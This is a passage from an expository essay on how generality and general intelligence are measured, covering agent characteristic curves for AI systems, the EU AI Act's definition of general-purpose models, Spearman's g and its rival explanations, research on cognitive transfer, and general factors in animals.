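An agent that solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond has capability c and an M of c²/2, so its spread is √(c² − c²) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Every other curve with the same capability has a larger M, and therefore a larger spread. Spread thus measures how far an agent's successes depart from this clean cut-off.

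For example, two programs are tested on questions graded from 0 to 10, with the same number at each level.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at difficulty 0 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Success at difficulty 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Success at difficulty 6 to 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability, Ψ | 5 | 5 |
| M | 13 | 25 |
| Spread, S | 1 | 5 |
| Generality, 1/S | 1 | 0.2 |

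The programs have equal average scores and equal capability, but A is five times as general. It is also more predictable. A user with a question of difficulty 3 knows that A will answer it correctly, while B has no better than a 50% chance. We can't tell from the curve whether B is a specialist that solves every arithmetic question and no spelling question, or is erratic at everything.

A system can be general in this sense without being very capable. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which used an earlier version of the measure, describes two agents that succeed at every task up to a certain difficulty and fail at every harder one. The cut-off is 5 for one agent and 2 for the other. Both have infinite generality, although the first can do much more. An assistant that handled only the simplest requests in every field would also count as perfectly general. People who call a chatbot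 general usually mean that it does many things and does them well, so we have to report both generality and capability to convey that.

To compare tests with different difficulty scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues convert generality to a scale from −1 to +1. A clean cut-off gets +1, success unrelated to difficulty gets 0, and an agent that solves only the hardest tasks gets −1. (The formula they print asks for the square root of a negative number whenever an agent does better on easy tasks, so we have to take the root of the size and then restore the sign.)

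### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to new and existing data. The table gives some of their results. The last column shows the correlation between generality and capability across each test's subjects.

| Test | Subjects | Mean generality (−1 to +1) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
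| Completing letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate cognition battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems, one human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |

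In most rows the correlation between capability and generality is close to zero, so we can infer little about how general a subject is from how capable it is. For example, two of the programs tested on letter series looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters. They had high capability because they could solve some very hard series of that kind, but they failed on easy series that followed a different pattern. Most of the people had higher generality than these programs. In one comparison that the paper plots in detail, the program was more capable than the person but less general.

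No single factor explained more than about 12% of the differences in people's maze results, so this group had no strong general factor on the test. Some individuals still had very high generality, while 13% of the participants did relatively worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. A study of correlations between people would have missed these individual patterns.

The rats' results cast doubt on the test. Their accuracy changed little with the number of odours they had to remember. They made mistakes with few odours and succeeded with many, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed memory capacity. Yet researchers often score the odour task by counting correct answers until the first mistake, which assumes that a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails.

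The strong correlation for image recognition deserves less trust. The images covered only a small range of difficulties, and the team warns that the experiment's design may have produced the correlation. The experiment compared only eight groups, one of which pooled the answers of 1,472 people.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than the other animals and the AI systems of the time. The results on letter series and images support this, but on another test, a simple reward-learning exercise, basic learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. All the data are from 2021 or earlier, before today's language models.

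A more serious limitation is that each row covers one kind of test. High generality on mazes means that a person reliably solves mazes up to some difficulty, but it doesn't measure their vocabulary. To measure breadth across fields, we would need a universal scale of difficulty that covers both mazes and contracts, which the team regards as a possibility for future research.

Even within one test, the choice of difficulty scale can change which program ranks as most capable and how capability correlates with generality. The team also examined 419 programs that classify irises into three species from the measurements of their flowers, and applied two definitions of difficulty to the same flowers and the same answers. When difficulty was defined by how many of a flower's nearest neighbours belong to another species, the most capable program was a neural network, and the correlation between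 capability and generality was −0.32. When difficulty was defined by how many yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most capable program was a much simpler linear method, and the correlation was +0.11.

The method may also partly explain the high values in the last three rows of the table. Those tests had no independent scale of difficulty, so the team split each task into a series of thresholds, such as scoring above 10 points, above 20 and so on. A subject that passes a high threshold must have passed the lower ones on the same task, which builds some success at easy levels into the curve. We can't conclude from the table that orangutans are more general than people.

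*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) partly provides a common scale by grading test questions on 18 demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge they require. It plots a curve for each of 15 language models on each demand. Questions from unrelated subjects can then be compared on one demand at a time. But each model now has 18 curves, and anyone who wants a single figure for its generality has to decide how to combine them.

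With a good difficulty scale, a steep curve would help with step 2 of the four-step argument, because we could use it to predict success on tasks the model has never tried, as long as we could grade their difficulty beforehand. It still wouldn't show that a single capacity produces the successes, because forty specialised programs behind one text box would also have an almost perfect curve if they all failed at about the same level of difficulty.

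### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

Dhar and colleagues think we should stop asking for that single capacity. They want to keep only generality and reject both realism, the belief in a hidden quantity behind the scores, and stability, the belief that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence as a whole.

As evidence, they compare several models' scores on Chollet's puzzles with the models' rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and find that the puzzle scores poorly predict which model people prefer. This counts against using puzzle scores to choose a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence against a hidden capacity, since people may vote for an answer because of its tone or length.

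They also offer a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises average performance over all three sports and gets a flexible robot. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and that robot fails at polo. A third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because, they say, no finite list of hidden quantities could reconcile the demands of the three sports. This last step conflicts with their own definition of realism, which allows any finite list. The engineer could write down the robot's scores at handball, badminton and polo and call that list its athletic intelligence. Every robot would satisfy that definition, so realism could be false only if we require the list to be much shorter than the number of tasks.

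Dhar and colleagues then use the agent characteristic curve to argue that average scores aren't enough, because two models with the same average can fail in completely different places. The argument is sound, as programs A and B illustrate, but it fits poorly with their formal definition of generality, which is an average score.

Their formula for spread has a larger problem. They credit the relation between generality and spread to the 2021 study, but the two formulas are different. Theirs is

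S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. This measures how widely the successes scatter around their own average. The 2021 formula measures how far they depart from a clean cut-off. For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond, the newer formula gives c³/12 where the older one gives zero.

The newer formula can rate a more capable agent as less general. An agent with a clean cut-off at difficulty 2 has a spread of about 0.8, and one with a clean cut-off at 10 has a spread of about 9.1. Generality is still 1/S, so the second agent scores lower. An agent that solves only tasks between difficulty 9 and 10, and fails at everything easier, has a spread of about 0.3 and scores higher than both. Dhar and colleagues say that a small spread should mean reliable success on easier tasks, so they can't have intended this.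 Going back to the 2021 formula would fix the problem without harming the rest of their argument.

Their argument that using n tasks brings a gain of about √n also needs correcting. With n tasks and m examples of each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their proof first limits the gap between a model's measured error and its true error across the whole environment to

1/√m + 1/√n

The first term covers uncertainty about the model's error on each sampled task, and the second covers the chance that the sampled tasks are unrepresentative. A few lines later, the limit becomes 1/√(nm), which is where the √n comes from.

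The second expression doesn't follow from the first. With 16 tasks and 10,000 examples of each, the first gives a limit of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, while the second gives 0.0025, about a hundred times smaller. More examples of each task can't close the gap, because they don't reduce the 0.25. The smaller figure would be right for the average over those same 16 tasks, where all 160,000 examples help.

Their limit for a single task has the same flaw. It is 1/√m, or 0.01 here, which would mean that we could learn a model's average performance on everything from 10,000 games of chess. With the missing term restored, the limit for one task is 1.01, and going from one task to 16 reduces it by a factor of nearly four. So using n tasks still reduces the limit by a factor of roughly √n when there are plenty of examples per task, but the limit for one task is much higher than Dhar and colleagues suppose.

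So in practice, the number of different tasks matters far more than the number of questions. Under the same simplification, reducing the second term to 0.1 takes 100 tasks, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000. The tasks must be drawn at random from the environment we care about, and developers rarely choose benchmarks that way.

### Breadth in law

Some writers describe levels of breadth in words rather than formulas. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grades AI systems by performance but, according to *Defining AI Agents*, divides their breadth only into "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised that division and proposed a five-level scale instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). An agent reaches the fourth level when it can operate in most areas of human cognitive work.

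Regulators need a yes-or-no answer about whether a model is general, because a company must know whether a rule applies to it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", such as documenting how a model works and publishing a summary of its training content. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition doesn't mention human or animal intelligence, and a model can qualify without learning efficiently or having one capacity behind its scores.

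The Act does not define how much generality is significant. Its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data by methods such as predicting missing text, should count. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a different rule of thumb, under which a model counts if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Model size and training computation measure what went into a model, and they stand in for breadth because they are easier to check. The Commission recognises that they can mislead. A model trained only to play chess or transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training exceeded the threshold, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

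## General intelligence as a correlation between human test scores

The general factor, or *g*, summarises correlations between test scores across a group of people, so unlike breadth, it can't be derived from testing one system alone. The correlations are positive even between tests that seem unrelated, such as vocabulary and rotating a shape in the mind. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Hundreds of studies have found it, and few results in psychology have been replicated as often.

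### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman based a theory of intelligence on this pattern more than a century ago. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, used examination results from 33 boys at a preparatory school, adjusted for age. He also measured how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and obtained a ranking of musical talent for the 22 who took music lessons. Because musical practice sharpens the ear, he left the other 11 boys out of his main comparisons with pitch. He found these correlations:

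| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, so boys who were good at Latin also tended to hear finer differences between tones. The correlations almost always get smaller towards the bottom and the right of the table. A single shared influence would produce that pattern if classics depended on it heavily and music less so. If two tests have only one factor in common, their correlation is the product of each test's correlation with that factor. Tests that correlate with the factor at 0.9 and 0.7 should therefore correlate with each other at 0.63.

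Spearman believed his raw correlations were too low, because measurement errors weaken a correlation. He corrected for this by dividing the correlation between two sets of measurements by √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between measurements within each set. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's series of hits correlated with each other at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives about 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same bands.

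Spearman then applied the formula to 24 children at a village school. Ratings of their intelligence correlated with one another at 0.55, tests of their hearing, sight and sense of weight correlated with one another at 0.25, and the ratings correlated with the sense tests at 0.38. The corrected correlation was again about 1, and Spearman concluded that what the ratings had in common was identical to what the sense tests had in common. This was a bold conclusion to draw from 24 children, especially as the same formula had given 1.04 at the preparatory school, which is impossible for a real correlation. The formula also treats anything peculiar to one sense as error, so the result can be 1 even if hearing and sight differ greatly.

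Spearman proposed that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Most of the later debate has been about whether it is one function or a group. He estimated the ratio of this common element to everything specific to the subject at 99 to 1 in classics, 74 to 26 in mathematics, and 19 to 81 in judging weights. He also found that two Latin exercises had something in common that two French exercises did not share, which one general factor plus a separate ability for each test could not explain.

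### How to extract a general factor

Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. Rescaling the scores as you would to calculate a correlation gives each test a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, so the four have a total variance of 4.

Next, look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the best choice is a weight of ½ for every test. The variance of that sum is a quarter of the four variances plus the twelve correlations (each of the six pairs counts twice):

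(4 + 12 × 0.5) ÷ 4 = 2.5

This maximum is the first eigenvalue of the correlation table, and the weighted sum is the first principal component. This component accounts for 2.5 of the total variance of 4, or 62.5%. The other three eigenvalues are 0.5 each. If the tests were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the first component would still account for 25%, so 62.5% is less impressive than it may look. The share also depends on the number of tests, and falls to 55% with ten tests that all correlate at 0.5.

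Factor analysis, which Spearman pioneered, is slightly different because it treats each score as a multiple of *g*, which all the tests share, plus a part specific to that test. The multiple is called the test's loading. Here each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71, because the correlation between two tests, 0.5, is the product of their loadings. *g* accounts for the square of the loading, or 50% of the variance. So the general factor accounts for either 62.5% or 50% of the variance in the same four tests, depending on the method.

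*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) reviews research in which *g* usually accounts for about 40% or 50% of the variance when large samples take a varied set of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the first principal component at 40–60%, and cites evidence that factors extracted from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. The general factor therefore isn't an accident of which tests a psychologist chooses. In Spearman's own table, the first component accounts for about 68% of the variance, but he tested few boys, and four of his six measures were school subjects.

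When all the correlations are positive, we can always extract a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. As Kovacs and Conway point out, finding such a factor therefore adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations. However, the factor's size is informative, as is whether one factor is enough to reproduce the whole table of correlations.

### Carroll's hierarchy

One factor usually can't explain all the correlations between test scores. Vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, just as Spearman's Latin exercises had something in common beyond the general factor. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed several independent "primary mental abilities" instead of *g*. But these abilities also correlated with one another, so a general factor was again needed to explain the correlations.

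John Carroll combined the two ideas in a 1993 survey that reanalysed more than 400 sets of test data. In his hierarchy, narrow abilities such as spelling or memory span are at the bottom. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned). *g* is at the top and accounts for the correlations between the broad abilities.

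For example, a number-series test might have a loading of 0.8 on fluid reasoning, and a rotation test a loading of 0.8 on visual ability. Fluid reasoning might have a loading of 0.9 on *g*, and visual ability 0.7. The two tests should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.40. Two fluid-reasoning tests with loadings of 0.8 would correlate at 0.64, because they share fluid reasoning as well as *g*.

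Fluid reasoning correlates unusually strongly with *g*. In one review of 14 studies, the correlation was 0.93 or higher in every study. In some, the two were statistically indistinguishable, though most of the studies were too small to detect a modest difference. However, a model with correlated broad abilities and no *g* above them can usually fit the same scores, so the hierarchy isn't the only way to describe the data.

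### What g leaves out

Suppose every adult in one town can do calculus, speak four languages, sail a boat and repair an engine, and everyone is equally good at each. Their scores don't vary, so there are no correlations between tests and no *g*. In a second town, people can only count a little and sort pebbles, but those who count higher also sort faster. A psychologist would find a general factor only in the second town, although the people in the first can do far more.

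Kovacs and Conway make the same point by imagining the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but no *g*. In Krakauer's words, general intelligence in psychology describes "correlations between abilities and not simply the number of abilities."

This also limits what we can infer about one person's mind. If John has a better vocabulary than most people, he will probably be better than most at mental rotation, but it doesn't follow that he uses one general ability for both. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, accepted this, writing that we could discover a mental process by observing one person, but could discover a factor only by observing many. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) traces this distinction between processes and factors to an old division in psychology between research on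 how minds work and research on how people differ.

*g* can be weaker in more able groups. Spearman noticed that tests correlate less strongly among people with high scores than among people with low scores, and many later studies have found the same. Some of this could be an artefact, since selecting people by ability narrows the range of scores and so changes the correlations. But correlations between tests have also weakened over time as average scores rose. Average scores on some reasoning tests have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. So we can't use the strength of *g* to judge how capable a population is.

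### Four explanations of the same correlations

The simplest explanation for these correlations is that people differ in one underlying capacity that they use on every test. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and later candidates include the speed of mental operations and the efficiency of the brain's wiring. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) calls this the *g* explanation and distinguishes it from *g* as a statistical summary. The summary is well established, but nobody has found a single cause behind it. One of the more promising candidates, the condition of the brain's white matter, explains only about 10% of the variation in *g*.

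In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that *g* can appear without any general capacity. He supposed that the mind has a large pool of small, independent processes and that each test draws on a random sample of them. If the pool contains 1,000 processes and each test uses 500, any two tests will share about 250. When all the processes vary equally, the correlation between two tests is the number they share divided by the number each uses, which is 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5. Four such tests would produce the same correlations as the earlier example, and a first component that accounts for 62.5% of the variance. A psychologist could not tell from the scores whether they came from a general capacity or from overlapping samples of processes.

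Jensen and Hans Eysenck, another defender of *g*, objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings, which is odd if a high loading means that a test samples many processes. They also noted that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks must share many processes.

The third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow. A child with a better memory can learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed an equation from ecology, where biologists use it for species that benefit from each other. In their model, each ability xᵢ grows until it reaches

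xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here Kᵢ is the limit that ability i would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Every person's limits were independent of one another, with an average of 3, and every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05. With this much help, the average ability settled at 12 instead of 3. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well.

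The correlations arise because a higher limit for one ability raises the others too. If someone's limit for memory is one unit above average, solving the equation shows that their memory ends up 1.14 units above average and each of the other 15 abilities 0.19 units above. Another person might get the same overall advantage from language, so both would have a high score on *g* for different reasons. Mutualism also fits the finding that scores in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, because in the model the correlations build up during development.

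Kovacs and Conway offer a fourth explanation, process overlap theory. They propose that tests draw on two kinds of process. Some are specific to a field, such as handling words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which keep a goal in mind and block distractions, and are needed in many fields. Different tests use different but overlapping sets of these executive processes.

A weak executive process can limit performance on many tests, even when the specific abilities are strong. In a simplified model, a person's chance of solving a problem is the chance that the executive processes succeed multiplied by the chance that the specific ability does. Someone with a 0.5 chance of success for executive processes and 0.9 for both verbal and spatial abilities would solve 45% of the problems in either field. Someone with 0.95 for executive processes, 0.9 for verbal ability and 0.5 for spatial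 ability would solve about 86% of the verbal problems and 48% of the spatial ones. This could explain why tests correlate more strongly among people with low scores, whose performance is limited more by the executive processes that all the tests share.

Memory research gives the theory some support. In one kind of test, people read sentences aloud while trying to remember the last word of each. Scores on verbal and spatial versions of these tests correlate much more strongly than scores on verbal and spatial versions of simple list-memory tests, which suggests that both versions rely on controlling attention. Tests of different executive processes often correlate only weakly with one another, so they don't seem to depend on a single executive ability. Kovacs and Conway simulated data based on the theory, without any single general ability, and found that a hierarchical model with *g* at the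 top still fitted the data.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities. On this view, it resembles a share-price index, which usefully summarizes the prices of many companies' shares but doesn't cause any of them. The reply *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) treats their theory as a contribution to research on *g*. This reading has some merit, because a small set of processes needed for almost every hard problem is much closer to a general capacity than Thomson's thousand tiny processes are.

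### What could tell them apart

Statisticians have shown that test scores alone can't distinguish sampling models from *g* models, and some versions of mutualism are also equivalent to a one-factor model. Telling these explanations apart requires other evidence, such as the effects of brain injuries, the order in which abilities develop, and what happens to other abilities when someone improves one.

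Brain damage can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway regard this as strong evidence against a single ability that people use for both. It rules out the view that people use only a general ability. But a defender of *g* can reply that each test needs both a general capacity and a specific one, and that the injury damaged only the specific one. Jensen and Eysenck cited the same kind of injury against Thomson's theory, because damage to a pool of processes that tests draw on at random should impair every ability a little. Process overlap theory explains these cases more easily because it includes specific processes from the start.

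According to mutualism, abilities such as vocabulary and reasoning help each other develop, so children who are ahead in one should later improve faster in the other. Some studies that tested the same young people more than once have found this pattern. These results don't rule out a general capacity, which could exist alongside the mutual help.

Overall, the evidence favours several causes of *g* over one, and executive processes are the best-supported explanation for a large part of it. But the case against a single capacity is based partly on researchers not having found one, and a capacity with many small biological causes would be hard to find even if it existed.

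### Does practising one skill improve others?

Psychologists test for transfer by training people in one ability and measuring whether others improve. They distinguish near transfer, between similar tasks, from far transfer, between tasks with little in common. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth began this research in 1901 by having people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. People improved, but much less of the improvement carried over to other shapes and sizes than would be expected if practice trained the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on the elements two tasks share. On this view, studying analytic geometry should help with calculus, but studying Latin grammar should not.

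Interest revived in the 2000s, when companies began to sell computer exercises for working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Fluid reasoning correlates strongly with working memory, so developers hoped that training working memory would improve fluid reasoning. Researchers report the results in standard deviations, and one standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points.

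A 2017 meta-analysis of working-memory training in children, by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, found an average gain of 0.46 standard deviations on other memory tests and 0.12 on tests of different abilities, which would be less than 2 IQ points. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet), a later analysis of 41 studies and 2,375 children, found that gains on memory tests were larger the more a test resembled the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) examined 50 studies of one commercial programme and found effects close to zero on tests of abilities unlike those trained.

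Chess looked more promising at first. Sala and Gobet's 2016 meta-analysis found an average benefit of 0.34 from chess lessons, and 0.38 for mathematics. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the chess players may have gained from the extra attention or the novelty. The same problem appears in the section on transfer in language models, where training on chat improved programming about as much as training on mathematics did.

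Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, pooled the results of meta-analyses. Their largest analysis of far transfer covered 233 results from training in working memory, music, chess and video games, including exercise games. When they kept only comparisons with groups that had done some other activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect on far transfer was zero. The estimated variation between programmes and age groups was also zero, which counts against the idea that a few programmes work even though most don't.

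They also explain why earlier studies could be so encouraging. The typical study had about 20 people per group, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3 would require about 175 people per group. When a small study finds a significant effect, the effect is likely to be exaggerated or due to chance.

Some researchers are more optimistic. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues found that practice on one demanding memory task raised fluid intelligence by 0.24 standard deviations, or between 3 and 4 IQ points. Critics replied that the gain depended heavily on comparisons with people who had done nothing. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* reports lasting gains in working memory but only a very small and marginally significant effect on reasoning, with results that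 vary by the type and length of training. *Cognitive Training*, a critical review of the field, notes that sampling error can produce such differences. Sala and Gobet wrote or co-wrote many of the negative meta-analyses, so these are not fully independent, though other teams have reached similar conclusions about working memory.

Studies of schooling provide the best evidence that broad improvement is possible. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between 1 and 5 IQ points. This effect is much larger than that of memory games, but a year of school teaches many different skills directly. An earlier study by Ritchie and others found that the gains from education looked more like improvements in specific skills than a rise in *g*.

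These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of Thomson's theory. If two tests each use 500 processes and share 250, practice that strengthened every process behind the first test should raise the second by half as much. Far transfer is nowhere near that large. A supporter of the theory would have to say that practice mostly teaches tricks for one test without strengthening the underlying processes. Mutualism predicts a smaller effect. In the 2006 simulation, a lasting boost that raised one ability by a standard deviation would raise each of the others by only about a sixth of a standard deviation. A single study would need more than 500 people per group to detect that reliably, though a large meta-analysis should find it if a few weeks of training gave such a boost. A general capacity that practice can't change would fit the absence of far transfer.

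A strong *g* is therefore compatible with weak transfer. People with expensive cars tend to have expensive houses, because both depend on wealth, but giving someone a car won't improve their house. Similarly, vocabulary and mental rotation can correlate across a population even if a year of learning new words doesn't improve anyone's mental rotation. Transfer can also be strong without a general factor. If everyone started out equal and gained equally in every skill from practising one, their test scores would show no general factor.

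## General intelligence in other animals

Researchers have looked for something like human *g* in mice, birds and monkeys. The phrase "general intelligence in animals" covers three questions. Within a species, do individuals that do well on one test also do well on others? Do some species outperform others on most tests? And do animals solve problems with general mechanisms, or with specialised ones that each evolved for one job?

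Scores on two tests can be correlated across species even when they are uncorrelated within each species. Suppose four chimpanzees and four lemurs each take a test of tool use and a test of memory. The chimpanzees score (7, 7), (7, 9), (9, 7) and (9, 9), and the lemurs score (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (4, 4). The correlation between the tests is zero within each species, but 0.86 across all eight animals, only because the chimpanzees scored higher than the lemurs on both tests. We can't tell from these correlations whether a chimpanzee uses one mechanism for both tests or two.

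### Do some mice learn everything faster?

*The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a later review, describes how Louis Matzel and colleagues at Rutgers University gave 56 mice five learning tasks in 2003. The mice learned to associate a signal with something unpleasant, to avoid a place where something unpleasant had happened, to keep track of their position from their own movements, to tell odours apart, and to find their way around a space. Laboratory mice are often nearly identical genetically, so the team chose a more varied strain to allow for differences in scores. Scores on all the tasks correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38% of the differences between mice. The group repeated the work with other mice and other tasks, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) gives the range of its results as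 38–43%.

That sounds close to the 40–50% usually found in humans, but small sets of tests inflate the percentage. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component accounts for

r + (1 − r)/k

of the variance. If Matzel's 38% is the share of a first principal component, his mice's scores correlated at only about 0.22 on average. Ten human tests with a first component of 45% would correlate at about 0.39.

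Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, avoided this problem by working with the correlations themselves. They collected 555 correlations between cognitive tests and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals. By the formula above, five tests that correlated at 0.185 would still produce a first component that explains 35% of the variance, so one factor can explain a third of the variance even when the tests hardly correlate.

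Studies of birds show how fragile these factors can be. *Wild psychometrics* reports on 20 wild New Zealand robins that took six tests, including ones for spatial memory and self-control. Most correlations between the tests were weak and not statistically significant, but all six tests loaded positively on the first component, which explained over 34% of the variance. With only 20 birds, the first component of six unrelated tests would typically explain roughly 30% by chance. However, randomisation tests supported the paper's result.

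*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* describes a more revealing check, in which researchers gave 31 birds nine tasks and analysed all 84 possible sets of six. A significant single factor appeared in only 14 sets, and only one set met the general assumptions of factor analysis. A team that happened to pick one of those 14 sets at the start could have reported a general factor without learning how much the result depended on the choice of tasks.

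The best reply to these negative results is that animal tests are noisy. A person can answer forty vocabulary questions in ten minutes, while a week of work with a bird may produce one score. If repeat scores on each task correlated at only 0.4, Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise a correlation of 0.185 between different tasks to 0.46. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies on 25 species, found low to moderate repeatability.

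Even very similar tasks can give conflicting results. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, pheasants' scores on similar colour-learning problems mostly correlated only weakly. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) compared several tests that are supposed to measure inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, and found no clear evidence of a common ability behind them. If scores on two tests of self-control don't correlate, we can't learn much about general intelligence from a low correlation between self-control and memory, because it may only mean that at least one of the tests is poor.

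I think that mice probably have a modest general factor, and that for most other species the samples are too small and the tests too unreliable to tell.

### Hunger, boldness and eyesight

Scores on different tests can also correlate positively for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A hungrier mouse works harder for every food reward, and a bolder bird approaches each new apparatus sooner and so gets more practice with it.

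Matzel's group tried to limit how much motivation, physical ability and fear affected mice's test scores. *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* describes one of the group's later test batteries, in which 98 mice did four tasks that differed in what motivated them and how they had to move. Hunger might help a mouse find food, but it shouldn't help one get out of a pool. An experimenter also held each mouse for 90 seconds a day, five days a week, for two weeks before testing, so that fear of handling would affect the scores less.

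Automated cages remove the experimenter from the test. In *A comprehensive and standardized pipeline for automated profiling of higher cognition*, mice worked through 11 tasks by choosing when and where to drink, and all three groups of healthy females learned all of them. But a thirstier or more active mouse could still have an advantage on every task.

Another possibility is that the tests share an ability narrower than general intelligence. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, points out that tests of supposedly different abilities may all depend on associative learning (learning that one thing goes with another). A single factor would then show only that some birds form associations faster than others. The study also found that females with higher general performance were less successful at raising young to the age of leaving the nest, so a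 high score isn't necessarily an advantage in the wild.

These problems get worse when researchers compare species. In the Morris water maze, an animal swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and it should learn the platform's location over several trials. Rats learn this faster than mice. But wild rats burrow near water and swim a lot, while mice avoid water when they can. According to *Rodent models in neuroscience research*, the two species did equally well in a comparable maze on dry land. Anyone who had used only the pool would have concluded that rats have better spatial memory.

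In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail turned this kind of doubt into a general hypothesis that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence, in either kind or degree. He attributed apparent differences to "contextual variables" such as perception, motivation and the movements a task requires. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species*, defend the claim that these species don't differ in kind, but accept that they differ in degree.

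Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute, because one can always suggest another contextual variable to explain a species' failure. Considering such variables is still useful, since many tests were designed for people or apes. The usual mirror test of self-recognition requires good eyesight, and a test with sticks and tubes favours animals with hands. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did about as well as great apes on a test battery originally designed for children and great apes. A success is easier to interpret than a failure, because an unsuitable test is more likely to hide an ability than to suggest one that isn't there.

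### Do some species do better at everything?

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period and counted reports of four kinds of primate behaviour: solving a problem in a new way, learning from others, using tools, and extracting hidden food, such as nuts from shells. They added published records of deception. They adjusted each species' counts for the amount of research on it, because researchers have written far more about chimpanzees than about lorises.

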